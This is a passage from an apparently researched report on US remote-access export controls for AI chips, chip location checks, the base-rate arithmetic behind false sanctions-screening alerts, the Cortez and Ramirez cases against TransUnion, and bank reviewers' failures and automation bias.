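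The rule would affect many firms. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm advising exporters on it, warned that farm exporters with almost no export-control staff would have to check who owned their customers, even when selling EAR99 commodities. Tracing shareholders through two or three countries costs such a firm far more than a cheap name search. Some firms would probably drop foreign customers whose ownership they could not establish, including customers with no listed owner.

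### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until recently, American export controls largely did not cover computing power that a foreign customer rented over the internet. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy an advanced chip could therefore use the same chip in another country's data centre.

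Exporters already need a licence to send the advanced chips themselves to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. This applies wherever the company operates. Crowell & Moring (2026) therefore advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners. BIS restated the requirement in June 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig, the BIS guidance makes exporters responsible for finding out where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

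The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies the same test to the customers of data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that will give such companies significant computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS has to administer it.

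"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how this threshold applies to "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta to a games company in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen. The sites have about 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, each below the threshold. If they are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the control applies, even if neither the games company nor its parent is on any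 list.

The exporter's duty also continues after the sale and can pass to someone else. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese-owned company more than the threshold amount of computing, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

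Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls for "robust due diligence" by data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories. In practice, a data-centre operator now needs to know:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether anyone in the specified countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer;
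- whether the customer is renting for itself or reselling the computing power to someone else;
- how much computing power the relevant customers can use, including across linked sites;
- whether the work is a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, which the rule exempts;
- whether any of these facts have changed since the chips arrived.

A chip exporter needs much of the same information before shipping, but it usually has no direct contact with the data centre's customers, so it relies on what the operator tells it and what it can check independently. BIS had already used this kind of second-hand screening when it began considering some chip sales to China case by case, making approval depend partly on the Chinese recipients screening their own customers (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The state thus relies on an exporter, which relies on a foreign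 buyer, which decides who may log in. Someone the buyer turns away may have no dealings with BIS or the exporter, and may not know that an American rule led to the refusal.

The headquarters test can also be hard to apply. Software can read a registered address, but a group that has moved its head office from Shenzhen to Singapore may still have its managers, engineers and main shareholders in China. A cautious operator may decline such a customer without working out whether the rule covers it.

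Operators that already served the affected companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. It had earlier told legitimate operators that they could keep using chips already in place, but in the November rule it makes claims about the legality of past deployments that the law firm Morrison Foerster considers contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

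BIS also added a simpler control based on destination. Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. An exporter can apply the destination rule by reading an address, whereas the remote-access rule may require it to investigate a chain of companies. However, the destination rule also sends many harmless buyers through licensing.

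When a factory makes certain advanced chips, BIS presumes they are controlled data-centre chips unless the designer has an approved status or the factory can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. If the evidence is missing, the factory must treat the chip as restricted, so an innocent designer bears the burden of the uncertainty.

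### Checking where a chip is

The paperwork for a chip shows where the buyer said it would go, and several proposals in Congress would require evidence that it is still there. Under the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, the Commerce Department could choose among methods that include data centre inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

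The signalling method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives an authentic reply within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore no more than 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a reply even from a nearby chip. The method can therefore clear a chip with some confidence, but a failed check is only a reason to investigate. If officials treated slow replies as proof of smuggling, they would wrongly accuse operators with poor connections.

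The industry questions whether such a system would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account. Even if Foster is right that Nvidia could build the system, his account doesn't show how often honest operators would fail a check.

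*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the text, which allows "periodic" on-site audits and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman argues that an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. The bill does not rule out surprise visits, so the audits' effectiveness would depend largely on how the department used its discretion.

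As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law. Lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip-export bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since Newsroom America described it in November as one of three chip-security bills under consideration.

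A location check could detect that a smuggler had moved a chip from Johor to Shenzhen. The remote-access rule addresses a different kind of evasion, such as an engineer in Shenzhen renting a chip that never left Johor, which a location check would not detect.

### How this differs from stopping a payment

Banks are strictly liable for forbidden payments, but strict liability covers only some export violations. A firm that ships controlled goods to an Entity List company without the required licence can face a civil penalty even if it did not know about the listing. But under the remote-access rule and several other end-use controls, whether a licence is required depends on what the exporter knows. If an operator's customer lies convincingly about its parent company, the exporter may have broken no rule, even though the chips will serve the sort of company that BIS wanted to exclude.

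Under a knowledge standard, firms may avoid asking questions. The regulations try to prevent this by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly likely to be true, which officials can infer from a deliberate effort not to find out. An exporter that ignores a Shenzhen billing address is therefore in a weak position to claim ignorance. How much investigation is enough is a matter of judgement, and a firm usually learns the government's view only if something goes wrong. The knowledge standard protects honest firms more than strict liability does, but it may not make them much less cautious.

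Exporters who are unsure about a sale can also apply for a licence. OFAC issues licences too, but a bank handling thousands of payments an hour can't seek one for each uncertain name. A manufacturer selling one expensive machine can apply and wait. The reviewing official can consider the buyer, the product and the intended use together, and may have intelligence the exporter lacks. This works for a small number of valuable sales. If the Affiliates Rule returned and thousands of small exporters applied for licences because they could not trace a shareholder, officials would have less time for each application.

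Wrongly released goods are harder to recover than a wrongly released payment. Another bank may still catch the payment, and the money may sit in an account that somebody can freeze. Once the sensors have left Malaysia in a private car, freezing an account will not bring them back. Officials therefore have good reason to intervene before departure, even on incomplete evidence.

Delay, however, can do more damage to goods than to money. A blocked payment earns interest while it is held, but a detained machine may incur storage charges and hold up a factory that needs it. Fresh food may be worthless by the time an officer releases it. An AI chip loses value as newer models appear, and a data-centre customer that loses access while its operator waits for a licence may have to stop work. Even if the government eventually finds the transaction lawful, the exporter or its customer will still have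 lost money.

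## How often screening stops the wrong people

Most people flagged by screening software are not on any list. Better software would flag fewer of them, but they would probably still outnumber the listed people it catches, because so few parties to ordinary payments are listed.

### Why accurate software still raises mostly false alerts

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, 10 of which involve a listed person, and its software flags 95 per cent of those 10 and 1 per cent of the rest. On average it raises 9.5 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,050 is correct.

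The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (c × p) ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of payments that involve a listed person, c is the share of those payments that the software catches, and f is the share of all other payments that it flags. Because p is tiny, raising c barely increases the share of alerts that are right. If the software caught all 10 listed people, about one alert in 1,000 would be right. Lowering f helps much more. If the software flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent payments instead of 1 per cent, about one alert in 106 would be right. For half of all alerts to be right, the software could flag only about one innocent payment in 105,000.

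The table shows how the result changes with p and f. The software catches 95 per cent of listed people in every row.

| Payments involving listed people, per million | Innocent payments flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91.3% |

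The bottom two banks have the same share of false alerts, but the last one stops about 100 times as many innocent payments. The shares match because the last bank also has 100 times as many listed people to catch. The share of alerts that are false therefore reflects how reviewers spend their day much more than it reflects the risk to an innocent customer, which depends on f.

Test results can mislead for the same reason. Allen and Hatfield built their test from equal numbers of identical pairs, true variants, lookalikes and unrelated pairs, so half of their 2,756 comparisons were true matches. On that test, software with the 95 per cent and 1 per cent rates above would be right in 99 per cent of its alerts. At the bank, the same software would be right in one alert in 1,050. Allen and Hatfield did not try to reproduce a working screening system, so their error rates can help in choosing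 between methods but do not show how often banks stop innocent customers.

### What "90 to 99 per cent" might measure

Compliance specialists often say that 90 to 99 per cent of alerts are false. The arithmetic makes this plausible for sanctions screening, and the true figure could be higher for some banks. But such a figure means little unless we know who counted the alerts, which alerts they counted, and how they decided that an alert was false.

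People quote similar percentages for money-laundering alerts, which causes confusion because those alerts come from different software. That software looks for unusual behaviour, such as a shop that suddenly deposits ten times its normal takings, and its alerts can't be checked against a list. A bank may count an alert as false because it decided not to report the shopkeeper, who might still be laundering money. A sanctions alert on a name has a right answer, since the customer either is or is not the person on the list. A figure for one kind of alert is therefore poor evidence about the other, and a figure that pools them is hard to interpret.

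The number of false alerts also depends on whether a firm counts sanctions entries or people. In 2005 a credit report on a Colorado woman named Sandra Cortez carried eight sanctions entries, all wrong. A firm would record eight false alerts if it counted entries but one if it counted people.

Her report came from TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, which sold lenders a service that compared loan applicants' names with OFAC's list. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blurred two different rates when it wrote in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) that TransUnion's changes to the matching had reduced the "false-positive rate" from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If this rate were the share of alerts that were wrong, about 99.5 per cent of TransUnion's alerts would have been right.

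The 0.5 per cent almost certainly measured how many searches produced an alert, whether or not the alert was correct. In a February 2011 letter, now in a U.S. Supreme Court case file, TransUnion told OFAC that fewer than 0.5 per cent of its searches produced a potential match. Internal emails from the same month give similar "hit-rates" for consumers who asked for their own files, 0.4 per cent for one type of request and 0.6 per cent for another.

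A fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent is still a large improvement, since about 45,000 fewer people per million searches would have had an alert against their name. But if the service had caught 9.5 listed people per million searches both before and after, the false share of its alerts would have fallen only from 99.98 per cent to 99.8 per cent. TransUnion achieved the improvement partly by requiring an exact match of names, which may also have let more listed people through.

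### Alerts, delays and wrongful blocks

None of these percentages measures how many people lose money or a purchase. A customer may not notice a false alert that a reviewer clears within minutes, but one that waits in a queue over a weekend delays a lawful payment. The bank wrongfully freezes the money only if it makes the further mistake of concluding that an innocent party is the listed one.

Wrongful blocks must be far rarer than false alerts, but base rates affect them as well. Suppose the bank's reviewers correctly clear 999 of every 1,000 false alerts and freeze the payment in the remaining case. With 10,000 false alerts, they would block 10 innocent payments. Even if they also recognised every correct alert, they would block only 9.5 payments that really involved listed people. More than half of the bank's blocks would then be wrong, although its reviewers made a mistake on only one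 false alert in a thousand. (The next section looks at how well real reviewers do.)

Official reports do not separate these outcomes well, since they leave out payments that a bank only delayed. They cover blocked payments, but the bank that files the report believes the match is correct, so a block can't be counted as wrongful until someone discovers the mistake.

Screening can also stop a payment because of a place name, since some sanctions cover whole countries. Suppose an American pays the deposit on a flat in Cuba Street, in Wellington, New Zealand. Software that searches the payment text for embargoed places may find "Cuba" and raise an alert, even though the payment has no connection to the country. A reviewer who reads the full address can clear the alert in seconds, but the tenant may lose the flat if nobody reviews it until after the weekend.

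### Sandra Cortez and the listed woman from Cali

Another federal appeals court ruling, the Third Circuit's *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), describes what happened to the woman with the eight entries. Sandra Cortez was born in Chicago in 1944. In March 2005 she went to a Subaru dealership in Colorado to buy a car on credit. Her credit score was about 760, which is very good, and the copy of her TransUnion report she had downloaded beforehand mentioned no sanctions.

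But the version that TransUnion sold to the dealership carried alerts that her name matched OFAC's database. The supposed match was Sandra Cortes Quintero, whom OFAC listed as born in 1971 in Cali, Colombia. Cortez was 27 years older, spelled her surname differently and had never left the United States.

The finance manager had never seen an alert like this. He looked up the list, asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad, and told her he would have to check with the FBI. The dealership had her keys and her down payment. She had arrived at about one o'clock and was still waiting at five. She said she had to leave, and someone asked her to stay. That evening the dealership decided she was "probably" not the woman on the list and let her have the car.

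Cortez then contacted TransUnion four times to have the alerts removed. Its staff told her there were none, because the alerts did not appear in the version of the report that TransUnion gave to consumers. In May 2005 the company wrote that the disputed information was not on her report. In June she asked the dealership to pull the report again, and it still contained four of the entries. A year later a prospective landlord received them too, although he rented her the apartment. Her daughter testified that the alerts often made Cortez cry, and that Cortez lost weight and took medication to sleep.

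TransUnion held Cortez's birth date but sent only her name to Accuity, the company whose software did the matching. It did so because a name was the only detail that all entries on OFAC's list shared, and some lacked a birth date, an address or an identity number. Those gaps meant TransUnion could not require a matching birth date in every case, but they do not explain why it ignored the birth date when an entry contained one, as the entry for Cortes Quintero did.

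A jury found that TransUnion had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. The jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. TransUnion argued on appeal that the Act did not cover the alerts, in part because Accuity stored the data. The Third Circuit rejected the argument in August 2010 and upheld the reduced award.

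Two months later OFAC's director, Adam Szubin, complained to TransUnion that the office was still hearing from people harmed by such products, and that a product without "rudimentary checks" could hurt innocent customers. TransUnion replied on 7 February 2011 that it already did more than rudimentary checks. It ignored aliases consisting of a single name, for example, and was about to stop treating Bob as a match for Robert. It expected to be able to compare birth dates after a software update later that year. But it also said that some customers had reported that their auditors and examiners wanted more transactions flagged (a later section explains why firms accept so many false alerts).

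### Sergio Ramirez and 8,184 other people

Twenty days after that letter, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law, and the couple chose a car and agreed on a price. TransUnion's report on Ramirez carried an alert that his name matched a name in OFAC's database. The salesman refused to sell him the car, saying he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name.

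The report contained enough information to show the mistake. It gave Ramirez's middle initial as L and his year of birth as 1976. The two listed men were Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Experian and DealerTrack also screened Ramirez that month, and both correctly reported that he was not on the list.

In its defence, TransUnion could say that it had supplied the listed men's details so that the lender could compare them. Its contracts also forbade customers to turn anyone down because of an alert alone. Banks divide the work in a similar way, but they have trained reviewers to check the alerts. A car salesman is not a trained reviewer, and according to the Ninth Circuit this one refused to take any further steps to check. Nobody compared the birth dates, because TransUnion and the dealership each left that to the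 other.

When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a credit report that did not mention OFAC. In a separate letter the next day, it told him that his name was a potential match but did not explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday in Mexico and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert after he asked in writing.

Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of everyone who had received a similar second letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011, a class of 8,185 people including him. The trial judge's order, which TransUnion appealed to the Ninth Circuit, records that the company could not identify anyone flagged by the service who was actually on OFAC's list. Whenever a person disputed an alert, TransUnion checked by hand and removed it.

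The service may still have found a listed person, because lenders were responsible for checking the matches and TransUnion might not have heard about a correct one. But the service had been on sale since 2002, and TransUnion had every reason to show the jury a correct match. The evidence is at least consistent with the base-rate calculation, in which thousands of people who share a name with someone on the list can apply for a car loan before a listed person does.

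The figure of 8,185 includes only people who asked TransUnion for their own files during those seven months and received the second letter. At a hit rate of half a per cent, that many letters would imply about 1.6 million requests. The figure excludes people who had a false alert but never asked for their file, many of whom may not have known about the alert.

The jury found for the class on all three claims: that name-only matching was not a reasonable procedure, that TransUnion had failed to disclose people's full files, and that it had left a summary of their rights out of the second letter. The jurors set statutory damages at $984.22 a person and punitive damages at $6,353.08, which came to more than $60 million for the whole class. The Ninth Circuit reduced the total to about $40 million.

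The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) then decided who could claim the money. To sue for damages in federal court, a person needs "standing", which means having suffered a concrete harm; a breach of a statute is not enough by itself. Both sides had agreed before the trial that TransUnion sent the reports of 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the seven months. The justices held that these people had standing on the accuracy claim because their harm resembled defamation, since TransUnion had told a third party something damaging about them. Although "potential match" was literally true, the justices reasoned that calling someone a potential terrorist does much the same damage as calling them a terrorist.

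The justices ruled five to four that the other 6,332 members, more than three-quarters of the class, could not recover damages. The false alerts about these members had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the majority compared them to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The members argued that TransUnion could have sent the alerts to a lender at any time. The majority accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent future harm, but held that risk alone did not entitle them to damages. Only Ramirez had standing on the two claims about the mailings.

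The decision limits what a company must pay for a false alert that no outsider has yet seen, but it did not approve name-only matching. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, thought it unsurprising that the method produced many false positives, and the 1,853 kept their standing to sue over it. The line between seen and unseen alerts is harder to draw in practice than in law, because a bureau compiles credit reports in order to sell them. In a brief supporting Ramirez, the UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) and two other groups argued that TransUnion had probably sent out every class member's report at least twice between February 2010 and December 2013. The agreed figure of 1,853 covered only seven months of that period.

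Cortez faced a long delay, and Ramirez met a refusal that no law required. Neither had money blocked. There is no public record of what happened to most of the 8,185 class members, because the jury heard only about Ramirez's experience.

### Whether some groups face more false matches

Ramirez and Cortez both have Spanish surnames, and the same brief argues that this was not a coincidence. By its count, nearly a quarter of the people on the SDN List came from Mexico, Venezuela or Colombia. It also cites 2010 census data showing that 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, and that the ten most common covered 16.3 per cent. The brief reports more of this "surname clustering" among Hispanic, Asian and Black Americans than among non-Hispanic white Americans.

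Exact name matching flags more innocent people in communities where many people share the same names. Suppose two communities each have 100,000 innocent people. The first has 1,000 different full names and the second has 10,000, all equally common within their community. If OFAC lists ten people with different names from each, exact matching flags 1,000 innocent people in the first community, because each name belongs to 100 of them, and 100 in the second, where each name belongs to ten. If OFAC instead lists 50 people from the first community and still ten from the second, the software flags 5,000 innocent people in the first, 50 times as many as in the second. This difference can arise without anyone intending it, even though the software applies the same rule to everyone.

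Spanish naming customs could widen the gap. Many people have two given names and two surnames, one from each parent. TransUnion told OFAC that its service required at least two names to match, such as a first name and a maternal surname, or a middle name and a surname. Under that rule, the entry for Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre could match a Sergio Ramirez, a Sergio Aguirre or a Humberto Ramirez, while an entry with one given name and one surname could match only that one combination.

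The brief is an advocate's document, and it offers evidence about names but does not measure how often TransUnion flagged Hispanic applicants compared with others. Its case about Arab Americans is even weaker. The US census did not collect data on Arab ethnicity, so the brief treats health researchers' use of algorithms to recognise Arab names as evidence that many Arab Americans share the same names. Such algorithms show that the names are distinctive, but a community can have thousands of distinctive names with few people sharing any one of them. A better reason to expect more false matches is that different Arabic names can become identical in Latin letters, as when Rashīd and Rāshid are both written "Rashid".

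The brief also argues that a false alert can harm some people more than others. An accusation of drug trafficking or terrorism may echo a stereotype that a Latino or Arab American already faces, and an immigrant applying for permanent residence may have more to fear from an apparent link to a government list. The brief's evidence on the health effects of stereotypes comes mostly from psychological research in other settings, including experiments in which students did worse on tests after researchers hinted at a stereotype. That research does not estimate how much harm sanctions alerts caused.

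Allen and Hatfield's study cannot settle the question either. They left out personal names because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic spellings of them, and judging whether names sound alike was beyond the study's scope. They also chose countries partly because they felt able to check the languages and alphabets. These choices were sensible for a test that people had to review by hand, but they exclude most of the names for which unequal errors seem most likely.

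Measuring the difference would require a large sample of people known not to be on any list, with their names as they appear in bank records and their self-reported ethnicity and first language. Researchers could run the names through commercial screening products at the thresholds banks use and compare the share flagged in each group. They would also need to repeat the test with birth dates, since a matching rule that uses them would have cleared both Cortez and Ramirez and might remove much of the gap. More of the gap would probably remain for payments, because the message often contains no birth date.

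A full comparison would also have to count missed matches, because a group whose names can be spelled many ways in the Latin alphabet could have both more innocent people flagged and more listed people missed. Equal alert rates would not guarantee equal treatment either, since customers with unfamiliar names could wait much longer for their money if reviewers take longer to check those names.

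## How well human reviewers handle alerts

Human reviewers decide whether an alert is right, and official notices show that they sometimes clear alerts on people who are listed. Experiments in medicine, airport security and identity checking suggest why this happens, although none tested sanctions reviewers.

### What a level-1 reviewer sees, decides and records

A level-1 reviewer sees the customer's record, usually with a date of birth and nationality, beside the full list entry. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reduces the job to checking whether the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date in the entry and whether the two names could be spellings of the same name.

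Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested computer models rather than people (a later section gives the results), but the 291-word policy used in the test shows what a reviewer's instructions can look like. Under it, a reviewer may clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is someone else. A birth date with the day and month swapped, or with the year off by one, does not count as a conflict. A missing middle name or a different word order does not make a name different. A different nationality is not enough by itself to clear an alert. If doubt remains, the reviewer escalates the alert.

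These instructions work better for a bank's own customers than for strangers named in a payment, because the bank usually doesn't have the strangers' dates of birth. If a payment to Khalid Rashad triggers an alert for Khalid Rashid, the reviewer has to know that Rashad and Rashid are different surnames, or look it up.

The reviewer also records the decision and a reason for it. If the decision turns out to be wrong, an auditor or OFAC may read that reason years later.

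There seems to be no reliable public figure for how long a sanctions reviewer takes per alert or how many alerts one handles in a day. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud in instant payments rather than sanctions screening, uses a median of six minutes per case, but its documentation describes this as an assumption with no public source. Six minutes still gives a sense of scale. The imaginary bank in the previous section had about 10,000 alerts per million payments. If it handled a million payments in one day, it would need 125 reviewers working eight hours each at six minutes per alert, or 21 at one minute per alert.

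A reviewer who spends six minutes on each alert would get through 80 a day. About one alert in 1,050 at that bank correctly identifies a listed person, so the reviewer would come across a correct alert roughly once every 13 working days.

### TD Bank dismissed four correct alerts

OFAC added Esperanza Caridad Maradiaga Lopez to the SDN List in September 2013 under a programme aimed at drug traffickers. According to OFAC (2021), she opened two joint accounts at a TD Bank branch in the Miami area in February 2016, and the bank's software raised an alert the next day. The bank's record of her name left out "Caridad", but her first name, last name and date of birth matched the list entry.

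The first reviewer cleared her and recorded the reason as "no match on full name DOB and geographical location". The software raised four more high-confidence alerts, and reviewers dismissed three of them for similar reasons. In February 2020 a reviewer recognised the fifth alert as a true match, and the bank blocked the accounts. Its fraud unit, which did not know about the sanctions problem, then credited one of the accounts, which reopened it. Staff noticed the mistake a few days later and closed the account again.

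The recorded reason suggests that the reviewer looked for a complete match and cleared the customer for lack of one. Under Huyut's policy, the reviewer would have looked for proof that she was someone else, which a missing middle name does not provide. TD Bank's procedures also clearly required reviewers to escalate an alert if the first name, last name and any other field matched, but reviewers broke this rule four times.

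OFAC counted 145 apparent violations worth $35,514.13. It thought it would probably have licensed all the transactions if asked, so the case is better evidence of the quality of the reviewing than of any danger from the payments. The bank responded by setting a fixed sequence for checking and escalating alerts and giving reviewers examples of how to treat spelling variations, transposed names and middle names.

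If TD Bank had put Lopez on a suppression list after the first dismissed alert, the software might never have raised the fifth.

The same notice describes a different failure, in which the software raised no alerts. Five employees of North Korea's mission to the United Nations opened nine accounts at the bank and showed North Korean passports each time. Staff often recorded the country as South Korea or left the field blank, and the bank relied heavily on a purchased list of politicians and officials that left out government employees of sanctioned countries. Between December 2016 and August 2018 the bank processed 1,479 transactions for these customers without a licence.

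### Bank of Scotland misread a customer's status

On 6 February 2023 a person listed under Britain's Russia sanctions opened an account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* does not name the customer, a British citizen who used a UK passport. Compared with the sanctions list, the passport had one letter changed and one added in the forename, one letter changed in the surname, and no middle name. Such variations are common when Russian names are converted to English, but the sanctions software raised no alert.

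Banks also screen for "politically exposed persons", people in prominent public positions who present a higher risk of corruption, and this check flagged the customer the next day. Bank of Scotland's parent, Lloyds Banking Group, used a commercial list for this check, and that list included the spelling in the passport. The group had not bought such a list for sanctions screening.

No one reviewed the resulting alert until 20 February. The reviewer searched the news and found that the customer was under sanctions. But the EU had removed the customer from its list, and the reviewer mistakenly concluded that Britain had too. The bank had not explicitly instructed staff to send every possible sanctions connection to a specialist team, and the reviewer did not escalate the case.

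The account stayed open until 24 February, when staff investigating a related account identified the customer. By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39. Of the £76,000 that went into the account, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, after the review had begun. A phone call to the sanctions team on the first day of the review might have stopped that money from reaching the customer.

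OFSI imposed a penalty in November 2025 and published the case in January 2026. Its blog post on the lessons of the case, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), includes the heading "Automation is not a safety net". OFSI advises firms to make sure staff know when to escalate a concern, whom to contact and how.

### State Street approved 45 flagged payments

State Street Bank and Trust administered an American company's pension plan. One pensioner was a US citizen with a US bank account who lived in Tehran. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for May 28, 2019* (2019) describes 45 payments to this person between January 2012 and September 2015, totaling $11,365.44. The bank's software raised an alert on every payment because of the Iranian address, and staff "stopped, escalated, reviewed, and approved" all 45.

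The match was easy to recognize because the record gave a Tehran address. But the State Street team paying pensions used its own screening filter and sent its alerts to compliance staff in the same part of the business, who were not sanctions specialists. The bank's central sanctions unit never got the alerts. The problem continued for a year after the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston told State Street about a related weakness in its escalation procedures.

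OFAC issued a finding of violation, which carries no fine. The bank moved the pension payments to its central screening system in 2015.

### Automation bias and habitual dismissal

Reviewers can go wrong with screening software in at least three ways.

| Failure | What the software does | What the person does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting silence | Raises no alert on a listed person | Assumes that nothing is wrong | The listed person gets through |
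| Trusting a recommendation | Gives a wrong answer | Accepts it | A listed person gets through, or the firm stops an innocent one |
| Habitual dismissal | Raises a correct alert | Clears it, because almost every earlier alert was false | The listed person gets through |

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. It can lead reviewers to miss problems when the system raises no alert, which psychologists call errors of omission, and to follow wrong recommendations, which they call errors of commission. Habitually dismissing alerts is close to the opposite, because the reviewer trusts the system too little. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this "disuse", and according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often cause it.

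This distinction affects which remedy to choose. Telling TD Bank's reviewers to be more sceptical of their software would have made things worse, because the software was right all five times.

The official notices don't record what staff were thinking, so they can't show which failure occurred. At TD Bank and State Street, people overruled correct alerts, which rules out automation bias about those alerts. They may have done so out of habit, but poor training or a misunderstood rule would explain the same decisions. At Bank of Scotland, the software raised no sanctions alert, which may have made it easier for the reviewer to believe that the customer was not on the British list. OFSI mentions only human error. TD Bank's North Korean accounts look more like a case of staff wrongly trusting the lack of an alert, because they had the passports in front of them. But staff had also entered the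 wrong country, so they may not have noticed the problem.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Most of the evidence on how people respond when a system fails to raise an alert is older. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people overlooked problems when automated systems that did not use AI failed to flag them. In a bank, this risk applies mainly to staff who work outside the alert queue, such as branch staff opening an account, because level-1 reviewers normally see only cases the software has flagged.

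More recent experiments have focused on wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI system. The AI improved their performance overall, but the rate at which they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice was about 7 per cent. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6 and 11 per cent.

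The experts assessed half of the images under time pressure. On those images, they relied on the AI more and made larger errors, but they did not abandon correct judgements more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The experiment had only 28 participants and one task, so we cannot infer from it how large the effect would be elsewhere.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials.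 That total appears to include trials with correct advice, so the rate when the advice was wrong was probably higher.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that their training may be the reason. But the cadets also identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and people who already know the answer have less reason to take advice. The two surveys were also three years apart. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that training in the use of AI would help a bank's reviewers, though it fits the idea that skill at the underlying task would help them.

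The *International AI Safety Report* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A bank's reviewers face the same temptation to take the easier option if they can clear an alert with one click but have to write a paragraph to escalate it.

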